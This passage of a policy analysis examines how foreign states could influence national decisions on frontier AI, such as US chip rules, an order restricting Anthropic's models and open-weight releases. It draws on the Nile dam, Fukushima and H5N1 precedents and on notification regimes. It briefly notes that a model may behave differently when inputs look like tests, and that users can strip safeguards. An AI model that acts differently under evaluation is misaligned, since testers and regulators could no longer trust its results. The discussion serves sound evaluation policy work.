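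On 15 September 2021 the Council agreed on a presidential statement, which needs the consent of all 15 members but does not have the force of a binding resolution. The Council encouraged the three countries to resume negotiations and reach a "mutually acceptable and binding agreement" within a reasonable time. Several members were concerned about shared rivers of their own, so the Council specified that the statement set no precedent for other such disputes. Ethiopia announced that it would not recognise any claim based on the statement.

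More talks failed in December 2023. Ethiopia inaugurated the finished dam on 9 September 2025 without a binding agreement, and Egypt sent another letter of protest to the Council. Ethiopia had filled the reservoir over several rainy seasons, which reduced the harm downstream, but it had already offered to fill it in stages before the Council first met about the dam. Outside the Council, the United States suspended some of its aid to Ethiopia in 2020, but Ethiopia kept filling the reservoir.

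The three governments kept negotiating, and none of them went to war. The Council's meetings may have helped, but nobody can show that they caused either result. Ethiopia filled the dam when it had planned to, so the meetings did not change the decision Egypt had complained about.

### Which conditions matter

| | US monetary policy | WTO product rules | Ethiopian dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage when others spoke | Before and during a policy that the Fed reviewed every few weeks | Often while the rule was a draft | Nine years into construction |
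| Stakes | Serious, but the Fed could adjust course | Mostly technical and commercial | Existential for Egypt, and central to Ethiopia's development |
| Repeated dealings | Regular G20 and central bank meetings | Several committee meetings a year since 1995 | Long negotiations, but only occasional Council meetings |
| What affected states could offer | Little that the Fed wanted | Similar treatment of the other side's exports | Money, power purchases or water-sharing terms, never agreed |
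| Visible change | Clearer warning, perhaps partly because of the forums | A small share of rules modified after comments | No delay in filling |

The stage at which a decision is discussed abroad matters, but it cannot explain all the differences between cases. The Fed could have changed its asset purchases at any meeting, but it still followed its domestic mandate. Early discussion gives affected states a chance to influence the result, but the deciding state must also have a reason to listen.

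Repeated dealings can provide that reason. A government that ignores comments on its food labels may later need a favour, when another member drafts a rule that would hurt its farmers. Nearly every WTO member both makes rules and sells under other countries' rules. The relationship is more one-sided in AI. Kenya cannot return the favour by consulting Washington on a Kenyan frontier model, so it would have to offer something from another field.

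The stakes probably matter most in whether discussion changes a decision. Ethiopia would have had to put off a national project, and Egypt would have had to accept a risk to its water supply, but Malaysia could postpone its hologram stickers without giving up its policy on medicines. Affected states will usually have a better chance of changing a decision if they ask for something that still lets the deciding state achieve its purpose.

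The November chip rule raises both kinds of question. An objection from Thailand is very unlikely to persuade the United States to let Chinese companies rent unlimited computing power. But a Thai official could argue that 90 days is too short for data centres to get a licence, or that nobody can comply with a rule that leaves "significant volume" undefined. These points resemble those that governments settle at the WTO, and BIS could accept them without helping China much. An objection to Brazil's place on the list falls between the two kinds, because the answer depends on how well Brazil prevents diversion.

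Publishing a model's weights is more like Ethiopia's dam on the Nile, but harder to correct afterwards. Ethiopia can still release more water if Egypt suffers a drought, whereas a developer can't recall published weights. But affected states would often want less than a ban. They might ask the developer to wait a month while hospitals repair their software, which would leave its purpose intact in a way that agreeing never to publish would not.

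### Why the success rates may mislead

Suppose governments have 100 disputes. Fifty are easy, and governments would settle nine in ten of these between themselves. The other 50 are hard, and they would settle only one in ten. If they take all 100 to a committee that has no effect, it will still record 50 as resolved, about the same share as the WTO's Council for Trade in Goods reports. If most decisions on frontier AI are hard cases, anyone relying on the WTO's figures would expect far too many of them to be resolved.

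A forum can also look worse than it is because it receives the harder disputes. The EU raises in committee only about 20% of the comments it sends to other members, according to earlier research that Cassehgari Posada and colleagues cite. Presumably officials could often settle the rest quietly, which leaves the committee with the harder cases. The dispute that reached the Security Council was harder still, since Egypt went there only after years of failed talks. The Council's poor record on the dam doesn't prove that an earlier hearing in another body would also have failed.

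The three precedents therefore cannot be ranked by their success rates. The studies of WTO comments are more useful because they compare rules that drew comments with similar rules that did not, although governments still chose which rules to challenge.

### What evidence would settle the question for AI

Statistics alone will not soon show whether discussion abroad changes national decisions. If discussion raised the chance of a change as much as in Lam's Canadian example, researchers would need to compare about 550 decisions that governments had discussed with 550 that they had not discussed to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and three American decisions in one year are far too few.

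A single case can still be informative if there is a record of what the deciding state intended. The best evidence would be a draft that a government showed to other countries, their written comments, and a final text that differed on a point only foreigners had raised. If American chip makers had asked for the same change, they would be the likelier cause. Internal papers or later testimony could show which argument persuaded officials. A promise to be mindful of other countries would prove little unless the decision also changed.

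Chance timing could also help show whether the forum changes decisions. A regular meeting will sometimes fall, by chance, shortly before one decision and shortly after a similar one. If states repeatedly narrowed the restrictions that were discussed before the decision and left the others unchanged, the forum would be a good explanation. A run of early, well-informed hearings after which states did exactly what they had planned would be evidence against its influence.

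The chip rule offers a first small test, because the interim text shows what BIS wanted and the comment period is still open. If the final rule lengthens the 90 days or defines "significant volume", researchers should check who asked for the change. If Thailand or Brazil requested it and no American company supported it, that would be the first good evidence that a foreign government had changed an American decision on frontier AI by argument, though through Washington's own comment procedure rather than an international forum.

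## Whether an international technical body can judge a national release

If Thailand asks Washington to relax the chip rule, American officials can answer that Thailand is arguing for its own data centres. Experts with no stake in the outcome would be harder to dismiss. International experts have reviewed hazardous releases at least twice, once when Japan wanted to discharge treated radioactive water into the Pacific, and once when American and Dutch authorities had to decide whether scientists could publish research on a more contagious form of bird flu.

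### The Fukushima review

The earthquake and tsunami of 2011 wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Water used since then to cool its molten fuel is radioactive, and by 2023 the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had more than 1.3 million tonnes of it in about 1,000 tanks. Treatment removes most radioactive substances but not tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. TEPCO therefore planned to dilute the treated water to below 1,500 becquerels of tritium per litre (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second) and discharge it over about 30 years. That limit is about one-seventh of the World Health Organization's guideline for drinking water.

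Japan chose this method in April 2021 and then asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to review its safety. According to the *Executive Summary* of the IAEA's report, the agency was to assess whether the plan was consistent with international safety standards, under terms of reference signed in July 2021. It set up a task force of its own staff and independent experts from 11 countries, including China, South Korea, Russia and the Marshall Islands. The outside experts did not represent their governments.

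The task force checked TEPCO's estimates of the radiation that people and sea life would receive and examined how Japan's nuclear regulator supervised the company. The agency also had laboratories analyse samples of the water to check TEPCO's measurements. The task force first met in September 2021, and five review missions and six technical reports followed over the next 22 months.

The reviewers did get TEPCO to improve its assessment. At their request, it added minor ways people could be exposed, such as breathing in sea spray, and estimated how much carbon-14 and iodine-129 would reach the edge of its modelled area. They also encouraged it to model a larger stretch of ocean, to show neighbouring countries that their doses would be negligible. TEPCO replied that its tritium would be undetectable at the edge of the existing model, which covered 490 by 270 kilometres, and the task force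 accepted this.

*The radiological impact on the public and the environment*, from Japan's economy ministry (METI), estimates the public's dose from the discharge at between 0.000002 and 0.00003 millisieverts a year. People in Japan receive an average of 2.1 millisieverts a year from natural sources, so even the higher estimate equals about seven and a half minutes of natural radiation. The regulator's limit was 0.05 millisieverts, more than 1,600 times the higher estimate.

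In July 2023 the IAEA concluded that the plan was consistent with international safety standards and would have a "negligible radiological impact on people and the environment".

### What the agency did not judge

Rafael Grossi wrote in the *Director General's Foreword* to the IAEA's report that the discharge was a national decision and that the report was "neither a recommendation nor an endorsement of that policy". But according to JAIF, Japan's nuclear industry association, he also said in Tokyo that the report contained everything Japan needed to decide on the next stage. Japan could therefore use the report to go ahead with the discharge even though the agency had not endorsed it.

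The IAEA's safety guidance includes a test called justification, under which a planned activity should do more good than harm. The agency did not assess Japan's justification for discharging the water instead of dealing with it in another way. According to the agency's full report, as summarised in the Japanese blog post *【資料】ALPS処理水の海洋放出 「IAEA包括的報告書」* (2023), Japan had asked for the review only after making that choice, so the choice was outside the review's scope. The agency added that economic and social factors can decide such a matter when doses are low, and that Japan was responsible for explaining its decision.

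Critics thought this left out the most important question, because a release can be safe and still be worse than an alternative. The Pacific Islands Forum, a group of 18 Pacific states and territories, had appointed its own experts to get a second opinion besides the IAEA's. Its *Forum Engagement for a Safe and Nuclear-Free Blue Pacific* (2023) describes the IAEA as a body "whose main objective is to promote nuclear energy".

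These experts proposed treating the water in the same way and then making concrete with it, for example for tsunami barriers. Tritium's radiation travels only a few microns in concrete, and about 97% of the tritium would decay within 60 years. *Response of four Pacific Islands Forum Independent Expert Panel members* (2023) argues that making concrete would empty the tanks much faster than the discharge and keep the contamination out of other countries' waters. The four signatories complained that Japan had never seriously analysed the idea, though officials had objected informally, for example to the water's salt content. They also criticised TEPCO's sampling and its experiments on sea life, so they did not accept the finding on safety either.

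Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs points to a series of meetings with the experts and six briefings for Pacific governments and the Forum's staff. It adds that the Forum's own leaders had acknowledged the IAEA as the international authority on nuclear safety standards.

Japan and the experts also disagreed about whose benefits count. Japan held that the discharge had to benefit society overall, not each country. The experts replied that if the whole Pacific was one society, all its governments should share in the decision. In the earlier invented example, releasing the model with the safeguard leaves the world 3 better off but each of the five other states 1 worse off. That release passes Japan's test but fails the experts' test unless the deciding state compensates the five.

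One of the experts, Arjun Makhijani, accused the IAEA of "ignoring one of its own fundamental principles", according to RNZ (2023), New Zealand's public broadcaster. CNIC, a Japanese anti-nuclear group, made a similar point in *IAEA Report does not justify ocean discharge of contaminated water* (2023). ARPANSA, Australia's radiation regulator, called the discharge an important step towards dismantling the plant and warned that delay carried its own risks in *Planned release of treated water from Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Plant* (2023).

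The critics were right that the IAEA's review did not show discharge to be the best choice. But if the IAEA had ruled on the alternatives, it would have come close to making Japan's decision for it. Japan could have avoided much of this criticism by asking the IAEA to estimate the effects of each option, including using the water to make concrete, before it chose discharge in April 2021.

### Who accepted the verdict

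Japan began the discharge on 24 August 2023. China banned all Japanese seafood the same day, although a Chinese expert had served on the task force. According to *Japan's Marine Product Exports in 2024*, Japan's exports of marine products to China fell from ¥87.1 billion in 2022 to ¥6.1 billion in 2024, and the remaining exports were inedible goods such as pearls and ornamental carp.

China partly lifted the ban in June 2025, saying that long-term international and Chinese sampling had found nothing abnormal, according to TRT World's *China partially lifts ban on seafood imports from Japan*. Products from ten prefectures stayed banned. In November China halted imports again after Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, angered Beijing with remarks about a possible conflict over Taiwan, according to The Nation's *China uses its Japan fisheries import ban as diplomatic card*.

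Nothing about the water explains the second halt, so relations between the two governments apparently mattered more than radiation. The sampling still had some value, because it gave Beijing a public reason to relax the ban when it wanted to. Technical cooperation also continued despite the new quarrel. In February 2026, Chinese and Russian representatives helped select seafood for the IAEA's monitoring, according to *IAEA Publishes Additional Monitoring Results for ALPS-Treated Water in February 2026* (2026), from the news aggregator AiSeek.

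The IAEA keeps staff at the plant. After a visit in December 2025, its task force again found the discharge consistent with the standards, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA backs Fukushima discharge*. When TEPCO started the 25th round on 26 October 2026, the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online still called the water "nuclear-contaminated" and the decision to discharge it unilateral, in *Japan begins 25th release of Fukushima nuclear-contaminated wastewater into ocean* (2026). Japanese fishers also remain opposed. Their federation said in August that lost markets had not fully recovered, according to Xinhua's *Opposition remains on 3rd anniversary of Japan's ocean discharge of nuclear wastewater* (2026). The IAEA had never been asked to assess the loss of markets.

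### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Nearly everyone known to have had H5N1 had caught it from birds, and about 60% of them had died, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Report on technical consultation on H5N1 research issues*. Fouchier sent his paper to the journal *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

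The US government had funded both studies. In December 2011 its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which could only advise, asked the authors and journals to publish the main conclusions but withhold the details that would let others repeat the work. The next month, leading flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days.

Under a framework adopted in 2011, countries shared flu viruses in return for fairer access to vaccines and other benefits. The World Health Organization (WHO) also warned on 30 December that the new research could undermine this arrangement, according to the list of documents in the National Academies' *Official Statements*. If foreign scientists used a country's samples and then withheld the results from it, that country would face the risk without learning what the research had found.

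The WHO held a meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. It invited people directly involved in the studies or familiar with them, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Preliminary Consultation on H5N1 Research Issues* (2012). CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports that the 22 experts included Fouchier, Kawaoka, representatives of the American institute that had funded them, and a member of the US advisory board.

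The group recommended extending the pause in work on the modified viruses and publishing both papers in full later. It wanted research on H5N1 to continue because the natural virus might still cause a pandemic, according to The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012). Participants also considered sending the details only to people with a good reason to see them, but they saw no way to set up such a system quickly.

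At the end of March, the American board reviewed revised versions of the papers and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. The board now thought the papers would not immediately enable misuse and that the results could help countries watch for dangerous changes in natural viruses.

The WHO meeting may have influenced this reversal, which came six weeks later. But some of the change could also be due to the researchers' revisions to their papers in the meantime, or to a new US government policy on overseeing such research, issued the day before the board announced its findings.

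The Dutch government held that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal, under EU rules on goods and knowledge with both civilian and military uses. He threatened to send it without one, then applied under protest and got the licence in late April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. A Dutch court upheld the licence requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, leaving open whether the licence had been required. A Dutch official could have blocked Fouchier's paper by refusing the licence, whatever the experts in Geneva recommended. Washington used the same kind of export control against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

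### Whether the Geneva meeting was fair

An obvious objection to the Geneva meeting is that two of the 22 participants wanted to publish their own papers, and others came from the institute that had paid for the work. Flu researchers also benefit from open publication. A group with fewer members who had an interest in publication might have given more weight to the danger of misuse.

In the meeting's defence, few other people had read the unpublished papers, and nobody could have established the facts without the authors. The WHO had also described it as a first meeting, to clarify facts and deal with the most urgent issues. But the group went beyond clarifying facts when it recommended publication. The WHO did not hold its wider consultation until February 2013, months after both papers had appeared.

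The WHO could have asked the authors and funders to answer questions and then leave before the others reached a conclusion. The best evidence that self-interest did not decide the outcome is the American board's unanimous vote on Kawaoka's paper, since the board's members had not done the research. But one member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter to the government that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce that result.

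### Why frontier models are harder to judge

| | Fukushima water | H5N1 papers | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agreed in advance | International safety standards | None for deciding on publication | None; companies and governments set their own thresholds |
| What experts can measure | Radioactivity, and from it the likely dose | Very little about future misuse | Success on test tasks, but not how many people will misuse the model |
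| Access to the evidence | Plant, samples, company staff and regulator | Unpublished papers and their authors | Depends on the developer's consent or on national law |
| Time from first decision to release | 28 months | About six months | Often weeks |
| Possibility of stopping later | Yes, before each round | No | Yes for a hosted model, no for open weights |

At Fukushima, the experts could compare a radiation dose with a limit. No such limit exists for the danger from a model, and governments may not agree on what to compare it with. One government might object to a model that helps a beginner more than an internet search would, while another might object only if the model adds to what people can already do with other public models. Washington and Anthropic disagreed on this point in June, over the method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards.

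Tests of rare dangers also give weak evidence. If a model fails at a dangerous task in all 100 trials, testers can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 3%. If the true rate is 2%, a criminal who makes 100 independent attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

Unlike a water sample, a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. People who download a model can also remove its safeguards or connect it to new tools. Before an open-weight release, experts would therefore have to test the most dangerous version of the model that someone could make, which they might fail to anticipate.

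The tests would also become outdated quickly. The Fukushima review took 22 months. In that time, at the UN scientific panel's estimated rate of progress, the software tasks AI agents can do would become roughly nine to 45 times as long. Tritium, by contrast, has a fixed half-life of 12.3 years, so a method for measuring it stays useful for decades.

Reviewing a model is easier in one respect, because a developer can give testers in ten countries access on the same day without anyone travelling to a site. The testers can then repeat one another's tests within hours. Reviews need not be slow if governments have agreed on the tests beforehand.

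### What the institutes' network can do

The closest thing to an international review body for frontier models is a network of national institutes that test AI. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) lists the network's ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, the other main developer of frontier models, is not a member.

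The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and narrowed its mandate to match, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. Britain coordinates it. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that the network is also meant to encourage innovation and create jobs and business opportunities. A country harmed by a model could therefore complain, as Pacific states did about the IAEA, that the network promotes what it is supposed to judge.

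The members had held three joint testing exercises by July 2025. The second tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). This matters because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Swahili, and the developer might not notice.

The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that can plan and carry out tasks with software tools. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). UK AISI's published list of participants includes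 every member of the network except the United States.

These exercises were meant to improve the tests, not to decide whether a government should permit a release. In 2026 the network also published a document on best practice. Countries now have people who can run similar tests and compare the results, which is part of what a review body would need.

The network gives its members no right to see unreleased models. Individual institutes mostly depend on voluntary agreements with developers, as the British and American institutes did when they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024. The EU's AI Office, however, has legal powers. Kenya, as a member, can help the network design a test, but membership does not entitle it to run that test on an unreleased American model.

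### What a verdict would need to carry weight

States would have to agree on what makes a release too dangerous before anyone knows whose model the experts will judge. For example, they could oppose releasing a model's weights if the model, with its safeguards removed, makes beginners much more likely to complete a specified dangerous task than existing public models do. They would have to define "much more likely" and update the comparison as other models came out. Without an agreed threshold, the experts could report test results, but deciding whether those results were acceptable would be a political judgement.

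The deciding state should ask for the review while it can still choose, and should name its options: release the model now, release it after a month, offer it only as a hosted service, or withhold it. The experts could estimate the harm under each option and leave governments to weigh it against the benefits. Unlike the IAEA's review, such a review would cover the alternatives, and the state would still make the decision.

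The deciding state would have to arrange access for the experts, because a developer can turn away a foreign institute. The task force at Fukushima could question the company and the regulator because Japan had invited the review. To judge a model, the experts would need a version without safeguards, the developer's own test results, and enough time and compute to try serious attacks.

People who built the model, paid for it or competed with it may have evidence to give, but they should not decide the verdict. The verdict should also record disagreement. The 12 to 6 vote on Fouchier's paper showed governments that a third of the board was not persuaded, which a statement of consensus would have hidden.

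Rivals are unlikely to let each other test their unreleased models. They could instead compare their testing laboratories, as the IAEA did when it had several laboratories analyse the same water. If American and Chinese institutes ran an agreed test on the same ten public models and got similar results, each would have some reason to trust the other's result for a model that only the other had tested. A government could still lie about that model or test it less thoroughly. The network's joint exercises are a step towards such comparisons, but without China they cannot build trust between the two main developers.

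A technical body could judge some restrictions more easily than releases. In June, testers who had been shown how to bypass Fable 5's safeguards could have tried the same method on other public models within days, without predicting how many people would misuse Fable 5. If they had got similar results, as Anthropic claimed they would, Washington would have had to explain why it had restricted only one company's models. Foreign governments would then have had independent evidence for their complaints about losing access.

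## How notice could be given without losing secrecy or time

Foreign governments can use independent evidence about a decision only if they hear of the decision in time. The deciding state has reason to keep quiet, because a notice might reveal secrets and waiting for replies takes time. Governments have faced the same difficulties with missile tests, reactor accidents, epidemics and nuclear exports. In each field they agreed beforehand what a notice must contain, and therefore what it could leave out.

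### Notices about missiles, reactors, epidemics and exports

| System | What triggers a notice | Deadline | Who receives it | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet agreement on missile launches (1988) | A planned launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile | At least 24 hours before launch | The other party, now Russia | The missile's type and purpose; the submarine's exact position |
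| Hague Code of Conduct (2002) | A planned launch of a ballistic missile or space rocket | Before launch, with no fixed period | More than 140 subscribing states | Technical details beyond the general class of rocket |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986) | An accident that may send a dangerous amount of radioactive material across a border | "Forthwith" | States that may be affected, and the IAEA | Accidents with nuclear weapons |
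| International Health Regulations (2005) | An event that may become an international health emergency | 24 hours after the state has assessed it | The WHO, which informs other states | Patients' identities |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | A refusal to license a listed export that also has civilian uses | No public deadline in days | The other member governments | Licences that a member grants |

A missile submarine is safe only while nobody knows where it is. The 1988 agreement therefore lets the notifying state give the place of launch as just a quarter of an ocean, or a particular sea or bay. It must give coordinates for the area where the warheads will land, but can make that area as large as it likes.

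These notices have continued even when relations were very bad. In February 2023 Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, but said it would keep sending the notices. In November 2024 it warned Washington about half an hour before firing a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine, although the notification agreement doesn't cover that class of missile. Both countries have satellites and radars that detect launches, so each would know if the other stopped giving notice.

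The Hague Code is voluntary and has a weaker record. The United States sent no launch notices under it in the early years, Russia stopped sending its own for a time in 2008, and China never joined. A notice can also arrive without reaching the people who need it. Norway told Russia before launching a research rocket in January 1995, but the notice did not reach Russian radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated.

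Governments adopted the nuclear accident convention five months after Chernobyl, which the Soviet Union had kept quiet about until a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Its weakness is that each state judges whether its own accident is serious enough to report. In autumn 2017 monitors across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals. No government had given notice, and Russia denied responsibility. The doses in Europe were harmless, so the state where the ruthenium came from could have argued that it had no duty to report.

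The health regulations narrow this discretion with four questions: is the event serious, is it unusual, could it spread abroad, and could it lead to restrictions on travel or trade? A government that answers yes to any two must notify the WHO within 24 hours of finishing its assessment, so a slow assessment delays the notice without breaking the deadline. The WHO can also ask a government about reports from other sources and should get a first reply within 24 hours. On 1 January 2020 it asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, and China replied on 3 January.

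Prompt notice can also hurt the country that gives it. South Africa quickly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and within days many governments had banned flights from southern Africa. Governments that saw this have a reason to delay their own reports in the future.

The nuclear suppliers' system deals most directly with government decisions. If Germany refuses to let a company sell a machine tool to a suspicious buyer, it tells the other 47 members, which should not approve essentially the same sale without consulting Germany first. Germany has no veto, but another supplier cannot take the order and claim it didn't know about the refusal. Russia and China are both members, so even political rivals exchange this information. Outsiders can't judge compliance well because the notices are confidential. The US Congress's audit office found in 2002 that members of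 several export-control groups, including this one, shared some refusals late or not at all.

These notices mostly describe what will happen or has happened, and where, but not how the technology works. A notice about an AI model could likewise identify the model, the people who will lose or gain access, and the date, without explaining how to get around the model's safeguards.

### When waiting is worth it

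A notice costs the deciding state hardly any time, but consultation means waiting for answers. Consulting before a decision pays when

p × V > d × c + L

where p is the chance that consultation changes the decision, V is the value of the change, d is the number of days of delay, c is the cost of each day, and L is the expected loss from leaks.

With invented values of 0.1 for p, 200 for V, 4 for c and 5 for L, the expected gain is 20. The loss is 17 for a three-day consultation, which passes the test, and 45 for a ten-day consultation, which fails. The break-even point is 3.75 days. In Lam's Canadian example from the WTO, foreign comments changed about five rules in every 100, which suggests a lower p of 0.05. At that value, the state would break even at 1.25 days.

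The expected loss from leaks, L, grows with the number of governments told. If each government has a 2% chance of leaking the plan, as assumed earlier, and a leak causes a loss of 50, L is about 5 when the state tells five governments and about 49 when it tells every UN member. Consulting every member would therefore fail the test even if they all answered at once.

The result also depends on whose gains the government counts. If only 50 of the 200 goes to the deciding state, a purely self-interested government expects a gain of 5, which the risk of leaks cancels out. It will refuse even a one-day consultation that would leave the world better off, unless affected states offer it something in return.

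A state that can reverse its decision should count only what it gains by hearing others before it acts instead of afterwards. Suppose a correction made a week later is still worth 180 of the 200. Asking first then adds only 20, and a 10% chance of gaining 20 is worth 2, which is less than the expected loss from leaks. If the state cannot reverse the decision, a later correction is worth nothing, so asking first could gain the full 200.

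Asking other governments causes delay only if it adds days to the decision. If officials are going to spend three weeks testing a model anyway, they can ask during those weeks without postponing anything. The delay, d, is then zero, and the comparison is 20 against 5.

Nobody knows the true values for a frontier model, so the test will not settle a close case. It is more useful for designing a procedure, because it shows which terms a government can change.

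### An emergency restriction

An official who believes that a model is helping attackers today will assign a very high loss to each day of delay. If that loss is 30 a day and the other values are unchanged, even a one-day consultation would lose 35 for an expected gain of 20. The official can also lift the restriction later. The government should therefore act, notify other states at once and review the measure afterwards.

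Under a less well-known rule in the health regulations, a government that goes beyond WHO advice and keeps out travellers or goods for more than 24 hours must tell the WHO within 48 hours and give its health reasons. Affected states can ask for consultations, and the government must review the measure within three months. The wording of this rule could serve as a model for AI, though many governments ignored the duty to give reasons during the Covid-19 pandemic.

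The periods would have to be shorter for AI. A hospital that loses a model overnight needs to know that night, and the June order on Anthropic's models ended after 18 days, long before a three-month review. The government could send its notice together with the order to the developer. The notice would give:

- the model and the users who lose access
- the time at which the restriction starts
- the general kind of danger, such as cyberattacks
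- an official who can grant exceptions for essential services
- the date of the first review

Weekly reviews would have given other governments two chances to influence the June order while it was in force. The restriction could also expire after 30 days unless the government gave reasons for renewing it.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, describes the June directive as requiring a licence to export the two models to any foreign person. The US government could therefore legally have licensed particular hospitals or power companies abroad while keeping the general ban, although Anthropic would have needed a reliable way to identify them.

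### A planned chip rule

Officials usually prepare a chip rule for months, so they have time to publish a draft. But buyers who see it may rush to import chips before the rule takes effect.

China's export-control proposal shows how a government can reduce that danger. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a list of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. They invited comments until 15 November. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), they required companies to register exports of the listed technologies from the first day, including exports already under way. Registration is milder than the proposed licences and bans, but it lets officials see who is hurrying to export. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no earlier revision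 of the list with such an interim system. It suggests that Beijing wants better data before deciding what to license.

Foreign governments and companies thus had a month to comment before China finalized the rule, whereas the United States invited comments on its chip rule only once it was in force. The US Bureau of Industry and Security could likewise publish a draft first and, from the same day, require exporters to report large chip orders for the countries concerned. With the invented values, a 30-day comment period passes the test only if the harm from delay is less than 0.5 per day, so the reports would have to prevent most of the harm that waiting would otherwise cause.

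The American rule's reach would also help, because a buyer who rushed chips into Brazil would still need authorisation before renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. A smuggler who moved the chips on to China would escape that control, and reporting alone might not stop him.

The bureau could announce some parts of a rule publicly and discuss others in private. Publishing a definition of "significant volume" or a proposed deadline for data centres helps smugglers very little. A list of target countries is more sensitive, so officials could discuss it privately with those governments for a few days. Each government could then offer better enforcement in return for staying off the list.

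Draft rules can still speed up the activity they are meant to control. ChinaTalk points out that the Chinese proposal does not cover technology already public, which gives companies a reason to publish powerful models before the rule is final. Officials can partly repair the damage from a rush of chip imports, but not from a rushed release of model weights.

### Who permits an open-weight release

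A government can warn others about an open-weight release only if it knows the release is coming. As of 2026, the American government does not require developers to tell it.

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported in August that the administration had settled the details of its voluntary tests for frontier models. Officials told American companies at a White House meeting on 4 August that the tests would not cover Chinese rivals' open-weight models, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported an exemption for open models. Outsiders could not check the exemption's wording because the White House had still not published the framework in September, according to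 CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The Straits Times reports that some American officials had considered restricting open-weight models, but much of the technology industry objected. In November the chip rule removed model weights from the export control list, so an American developer can normally publish them without asking permission. The government could presumably still try to stop a particular release with an order like the one in June, if it learned of the plan in time.

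China's policy was unsettled for most of the year. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called in a July speech both for more open-source AI and for AI to remain secure and controllable. In August Webster concluded that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two goals.

The October proposal gives Chinese officials a much larger role. Companies would need a licence to export the weights and other core technology of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

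- its training took at least 10^26 computing operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities

In October ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models above the parameter threshold and none above the computing threshold. The largest training runs had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the computing threshold. Companies could also avoid the rule by designing models with slightly fewer than 2 trillion parameters.

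Open-weight releases might be approved easily, since Akin reports that "automatic authorization" may be available for technology that a company makes open-source. But the firm considers it unsettled which activities companies must register, and it is not entirely clear whether the exemption for technology that is already public covers the first publication. In December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the licensing rules as a proposal, and only the duty to register was in force.

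Officials seem to have begun handling open releases anyway. On 22 October a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster said that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and "the procedures for open-sourcing and authorising overseas use", according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). If that is accurate, the developers completed the procedures within six days of the announcement. But the post was meant to reassure the industry, and it is weaker evidence than a published approval would be.

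China's officials may not consider what matters to affected states. ChinaTalk groups the controls on frontier models with controls that mainly protect intellectual property. A Chinese official might refuse a licence because a foreign rival could copy the model's design, but grant one for a model that could help criminals attack a hospital in Kenya. Some other parts of the proposal, such as the controls on AI that finds software flaws or writes malicious code, would help foreigners more.

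Neither China nor the United States has promised to tell other states before a frontier model is released. China could do so more easily because it already receives information from developers and could pass some of it on. The United States would first have to ask its developers for the same information.

### Consulting before weights are published

The case for prior consultation is strongest here, because a correction after publication does little good. The risk of leaks is also lower than for a chip rule, and officials would mainly need to protect the test results that show how to misuse the model.

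High stakes can justify a longer wait than the few days in the earlier calculation. Suppose the model could help someone cause a disaster, so that a change in the release plan would be worth 2,000, and consultation has a 5% chance of producing that change. The expected gain is then 100. If each day of delay still loses 4 and the risk of a leak still counts for 5, the government can wait nearly 24 days. Three weeks of consultation would be worthwhile, but the six months that the International Law Commission allows would be far too long.

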